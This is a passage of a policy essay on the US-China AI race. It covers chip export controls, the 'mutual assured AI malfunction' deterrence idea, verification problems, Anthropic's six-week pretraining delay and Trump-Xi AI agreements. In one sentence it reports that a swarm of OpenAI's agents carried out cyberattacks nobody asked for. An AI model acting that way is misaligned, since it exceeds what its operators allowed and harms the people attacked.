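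If America has a tenfold advantage over China in useful compute and training becomes 2% more expensive, the same money gives it 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8 times as much as China. If a tenfold advantage gives America a lead of one to two years, and multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of time to the lead, the extra 2% sets America back by about three to six days.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* praises the argument but disputes the estimate, saying the extra cost stays at 1–2% only under certain conditions. Alexander had acknowledged that his estimate might be off by a factor of ten. A 10% cost would still leave America with about nine times China's compute, though he admitted that several such costs together could decide a close race.

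His figures are a good answer to anyone who opposes these bills because of China, but they don't show that America would keep its lead under the kind of slowdown Wright wants. A six-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of a one-to-two-year lead, and Alexander notes that most people who discuss a pause want China to join it.

Alexander thinks chip controls matter far more to the race than safety rules do. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. He finds it absurd for people who panic over a safety bill to support such sales.

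Alexander also writes that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", because people who understand what superintelligence could do are reluctant to let dictators have it. This clearly confirms Wright's description, at least for one prominent writer. But Alexander also thinks American safety rules might help the Chinese officials and researchers who want similar rules at home, and that location devices on chips would help governments monitor an international pause.

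The controls could undermine that last benefit. Washington can require location devices on chips that American companies design, but not on Chinese ones. Labenz had heard analysts say that cutting China off would push it to build its own chip industry. Alexander replies that China will do this whether or not it can buy American chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage will deter both the United States and China from an open bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because retaliation would destroy them too. If the United States seemed about to reach AGI, China might hack its data centres or even bomb them. American leaders who expected this would hold back, and the threat of American sabotage would restrain China.

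This argument is awkward for anyone who wants a decisive lead, because if the deterrent works, America can be somewhat ahead but can't safely try for the durable superiority Amodei described.

Hendrycks discussed the idea with Wright on a podcast in March 2025. Wright realised afterwards that he had never stated his main objection outright, so he wrote it down to accompany the recording. Hendrycks therefore could not answer it in that form during the conversation.

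The objection is that the rules are much less clear than in nuclear deterrence, so each side can easily misread the other. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but a bid for AI dominance happens gradually, and the two governments may disagree about whether it is happening. Wright's example is the chip controls, which he suspects alarm Beijing more than American officials realise. The threat would keep the peace only if Washington could reliably tell when its rival feels cornered, and he thinks it has a very poor record at this.

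Suppose, for illustration, that China would resort to sabotage once America was six months ahead, but American officials believe it would wait until the lead reached a year. With a lead of eight months, the Americans would feel safe while the Chinese prepared sabotage. The two governments could tell each other how large a lead they would tolerate, but they would still have to agree on how large the current lead was.

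Uncertainty might also make leaders more careful, since a government that doesn't know where the limit is has a reason to stay well away from it. And if Washington is as bad at reading Beijing as Wright says, his own plan to negotiate would suffer too. His objection is still serious, because diplomats can correct a misreading at the next meeting, while bombing a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

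Wright returned to the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *The US-China AI Race* (2026), a conversation with Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They also discussed whether a global pause is possible and the case against global governance of AI. A year earlier, in an episode posted by Bloggingheads.tv (2025), Wright and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, discussed whether the chip war was smart and what to make of Amodei's grand strategy. Adler has separately reported widespread fear among policy experts who publish work against Nvidia's interests. Someone could make this criticism of how Nvidia defends its chip sales without supporting the controls.

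### Could either side check what the other was building?

Labenz agreed with more of Wright's case than most of the people Wright talked to did. He disliked the plan to hold China down until it had to accept American terms, and he wanted the two economies to stay connected because separating them would make war easier. But he also thought it prudent for America to make some advanced chips at home, and he knew of no good alternative to the prevailing strategy. Mowshowitz had told him all the options were bad.

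His main difficulty was verification. He imagined a "joint custody island" in the Pacific, where American and Chinese researchers would work together in a data centre with its own nuclear reactor and perhaps no internet connection. Neither government could seize the place without destroying it. Demonstrations of AI systems behaving dangerously might persuade both sides that they needed such an arrangement.

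But each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret at home. Both countries will keep building data centres for ordinary purposes, and nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is being used for. Labenz also thought China could see much more of the West than the West could see of China, so Americans would have particular reason to worry.

Wright answered that Americans would consider such an arrangement with Britain difficult but possible, which is why his plan puts better relations with China before inspections. But Americans would be relaxed about a secret British project mainly because they don't fear Britain, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether inspectors could find a secret project in a country Americans fear.

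Supporters of the prevailing strategy had trouble saying what would come next. At The Curve, a former national security official described a future of closer ties between the government and AI companies, more domestic production and tighter limits on China. When Labenz asked how China would respond, the official admitted that he had no good answer. The most hopeful thing he could suggest was that Trump likes to make deals.

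Rozenshtein, who now works at Anthropic, pressed Wright on institutions when they talked in June 2026. Rozenshtein thought even hawks would cooperate with China if they could, so the question was whether any institutions could make cooperation rational for both sides and keep either from cheating. When he asked how the world would get there, Wright turned to cognitive empathy and mindfulness. Rozenshtein, who has been influenced by Wright's writing on Buddhism, said he wanted this to work but worried that it wouldn't.

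He had found the biggest gap in Wright's position. Better understanding might make leaders more willing to sign an agreement, but they would still need a way to catch cheating.

Reviewers of *The God Test* had similar doubts. Publishers Weekly called Wright's solutions "overly simplistic", and Finite Ape complained that he never asks whether what he wants could happen. Scialabba (2026) thought the case for international governance of AI was a "no-brainer", but added that nuclear disarmament had been one for 60 years and strict control of greenhouse gases for 30. None of them proposed that America seek a decisive lead instead.

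The New Republic's reviewer also favours global governance but doubts that AI or any other tool will force humanity to grow up. Bayesian Investor is a little more hopeful, because outside threats often end tribal fights and because AI companies have so far had good reasons to make their chatbots talk in ways that reduce polarisation. In normal times, Bayesian Investor would have expected the change of heart Wright calls for to come too late to prevent a catastrophe, but now finds it only a little more bizarre than what is likely to happen once AIs are smarter than people.

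## What the evidence shows about chip controls, the use of a lead and cooperation

The chip controls have been in force for four years, long enough to check some of the predictions people made about them. Supporters expected China to run short of compute and its models to fall behind. Critics expected China to build its own chip industry sooner than it otherwise would have, and to keep up with America anyway.

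### China's chips and models

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* sets out the critics' case as it stood in mid-2025. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released two advanced models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls, and Huawei's effort to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China. It also argued that the controls had cost chip companies in America and allied countries hundreds of billions of dollars. But Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it could get as much compute as it wanted. Both may be right, since a company can make good models with limited compute and better ones with more.

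The available figures on hardware favour the supporters. In the estimate that Anthropic cites, Huawei's computing capacity is a few percent of Nvidia's, and that share halves in 2027. China can still make more chips every year while the gap widens. For example, if Nvidia's capacity tripled over that period, Huawei's share would halve even if its own capacity grew by half.

But this compares two companies rather than two countries, so it leaves out Huawei's Chinese rivals, the chips Google designs for itself, and any chips Chinese developers smuggle in or rent abroad. The company that publicized the comparison also campaigns for tighter controls. The Institute for Progress projections that Scott Alexander used do compare countries, but the American advantage in them varies more than tenfold, depending on smuggling and on what the US government allows Nvidia to sell to China.

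The gap between models is much smaller. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models", in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He did not say in that passage how he measured the lead. People usually measure such a lag by how long a Chinese model takes to match an American model's earlier score. This works only for models outsiders can test, so it misses any that the American companies keep private.

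The lag depends on more than chips. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American models, a shortcut called distillation. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. If he is right, at least part of any increase in the lag is due to the obstacles to distillation rather than the chip controls.

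Growth in Chinese chip output can't show that the controls backfired, because China might have built its industry anyway. Beijing set up a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese factories now make 400 units of compute a year and would have made 300 without the controls. The controls have then added 100 units, but nobody can observe the 300, so production figures can't establish the size of the effect. If the controls also keep out 500 units a year of American chips, China has 400 fewer units a year than it would have had without them. Critics could reply that the factories will still be there in ten years, when the extra output may exceed the lost imports.

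The controls also combine two policies with opposite effects on Chinese chipmakers. Limits on chip sales give them customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia, while limits on chipmaking equipment make it harder to serve those customers. A government worried that the controls will backfire could relax the limits on chips and keep the limits on equipment. David Sacks has argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to make its own.

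### What happened to the H200

Trump's decision of December 2025 to allow H200 sales came close to testing Sacks's theory. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. But in July an American trade official said very few chips had reached China, and in September Chinese customs officers were still blocking them. On the American side, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the export control bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

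Some licensed chips reached China before Nvidia stopped shipping there. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim head, announced the halt in November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, after selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the latest quarter. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, about a tenth of what the ten companies had permission to buy.

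The Commerce Department tightened the controls the day before Kress's announcement. The new rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to a CNN report relayed in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Anthropic had complained about Chinese companies using such data centres abroad.

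The evidence counts against Sacks's theory. Beijing turned away American chips for months, which suggests, as Alexander argued, that it wants its own industry whether or not it can buy from Nvidia. But the controls may have helped convince Beijing that it needs one. In April 2025 Washington banned the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. That gave Beijing good reason not to depend on the H200, and the halt in November 2026 is unlikely to have reassured it.

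It is too early to know much about how the sales affect Chinese models. Companies that received chips in the autumn still have to install them and train models on them, so any effect will probably appear in 2027.

### Whether companies spend a lead on safety

Amodei argues that a lead gives developers time, which implies that a company that feels ahead will slow down to make its systems safer. Wright predicts that rivalry with China will push companies to go faster and politicians to leave them alone. Both can cite recent events in support.

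In September 2026 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within a day, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, though Huang had already dissented. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks Washington to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

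Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

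The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, was less impressed. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives the group's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic has not stopped its research, so its staff and its existing AI systems can keep finding improvements while the big training run waits.

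The two ways of counting give very different estimates of how much of its lead Anthropic used. If the lead is six to twelve months, six weeks is 12% to 23% of it, while two to three days is about 0.5% to 1.6%. The smaller figures better indicate how much the delay helps China catch up, but they are a poor measure of the delay's value for safety, because six weeks of security work could matter a great deal even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

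Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and moved on to refining them. Dearnaley in effect answered such doubts by listing other sacrifices the company was making, including moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both ideas in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait. They are still modest because researchers can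 keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, but they come from the same group's modelling, so they aren't independent confirmation.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's original proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

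On Amodei's own numbers, the American lead may be too short for the delay he thinks could help. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, a delay that long would use up all of it unless China slowed down too. China might slow down somewhat without meaning to, since Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to learn from. Otherwise America has to lengthen its lead or reach an agreement. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. That is close to Wright's view, and it comes from people at the centre of the AI safety community.

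Much of the industry has used China as a reason to go faster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." A group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race in 2025. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, but the article also names Open Philanthropy among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

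The examples show that companies find the argument useful, but not how often it changes a politician's mind. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, for instance, but his main objection was that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them.

Few of these lobbyists belong to the AI safety community, which generally wanted the rules the lobbyists opposed. Amodei, unlike them, supports regulation. When people cite China as a reason not to regulate, he answers that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz approves of this answer in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). But Amodei also rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In 2017, according to The Cairo Review, he warned that an AI race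 between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

A company that thinks it is ahead will sometimes slow down, but so far by very little. Supporters of the controls can rightly say that nobody has tried this with a long lead. But when Amodei explained why six weeks was a lot, the first competitors he mentioned were American.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

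Wright's claim about rivalry could mean that the two countries can't agree on anything important while the chip war continues or, more weakly, that their agreements will be too shallow to deal with the dangers.

Trump's first talks with Xi on AI safety, in Beijing in May 2026, produced less than Biden's 2024 agreement with Xi on nuclear command. Stan writes that the two sides discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing.

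They did better in September, when Xi visited the White House. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The governments nevertheless set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence." The incident channel could help prevent the mistaken retaliation that Wright warned about in April.

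Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

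Washington tightened the chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still reached these understandings. That is good evidence against the strong version of Wright's claim. It also counts against the Cairo Review article's prediction that American policy would keep blocking progress towards an international safety regime, unless a dialogue and a hotline are too little to call progress.

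The weaker version looks much better. None of these announcements limits the AI systems that either country may build, and none lets inspectors into a data centre. Each government still knows about as little as before about what the other is training, which is the problem Wright most wants to solve.

It is less clear that rivalry is why the agreements are so limited. Trump also dislikes AI regulation at home, and he might have resisted strict rules even if China had been far behind. Beijing also has reservations. Stan reports that it dismissed the American industry's proposal to slow down as fearmongering.

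Transformer has some direct evidence of the effect Wright describes. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which announced a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it comes from the Chinese side, which American hawks and doves usually have to guess about.

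The same article questions whether China is racing towards AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive plan it has published for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. In its latest five-year plan, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. If these documents reflect what Chinese leaders want, Americans have less reason to fear a desperate contest, but Chinese leaders also have less reason to make sacrifices for a treaty against a danger they don't expect soon.

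China has meanwhile started to copy the American approach. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it may not restrict much, but it gives Beijing controls it could offer to relax in a negotiation.

### Chips in exchange for rules

There is no public sign that Washington has ever tried Wright's bargain of trading chips for AI rules, though it could have done so privately. After the May summit, the American trade representative said chip controls had not come up. The September announcements on AI included promises of talks and a way to report incidents, but did not mention chips. In November, Washington tightened the controls.

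Washington asked for money in return for allowing the H200 sales. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). From Wright's point of view, this wasted part of Washington's leverage.

The episode also casts doubt on how strong the leverage was. A government that blocks H200s at its own border is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors in exchange for more of those chips. Newer chips might tempt it, and so might chipmaking equipment, which would help it build the industry it evidently wants. But hawks would be most reluctant to sell the equipment, because it could make later controls useless.

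Amodei would not make the trade. He wants Washington to seek agreement with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he supports three bills on chips. Mowshowitz supports them too, from what he knows of them. The AI Futures Project would instead offer Beijing a pause in American AI research. Lifland wants American companies to begin it as soon as possible, partly to convince China that they are serious, while Washington tries very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have America resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway. America would then go as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.
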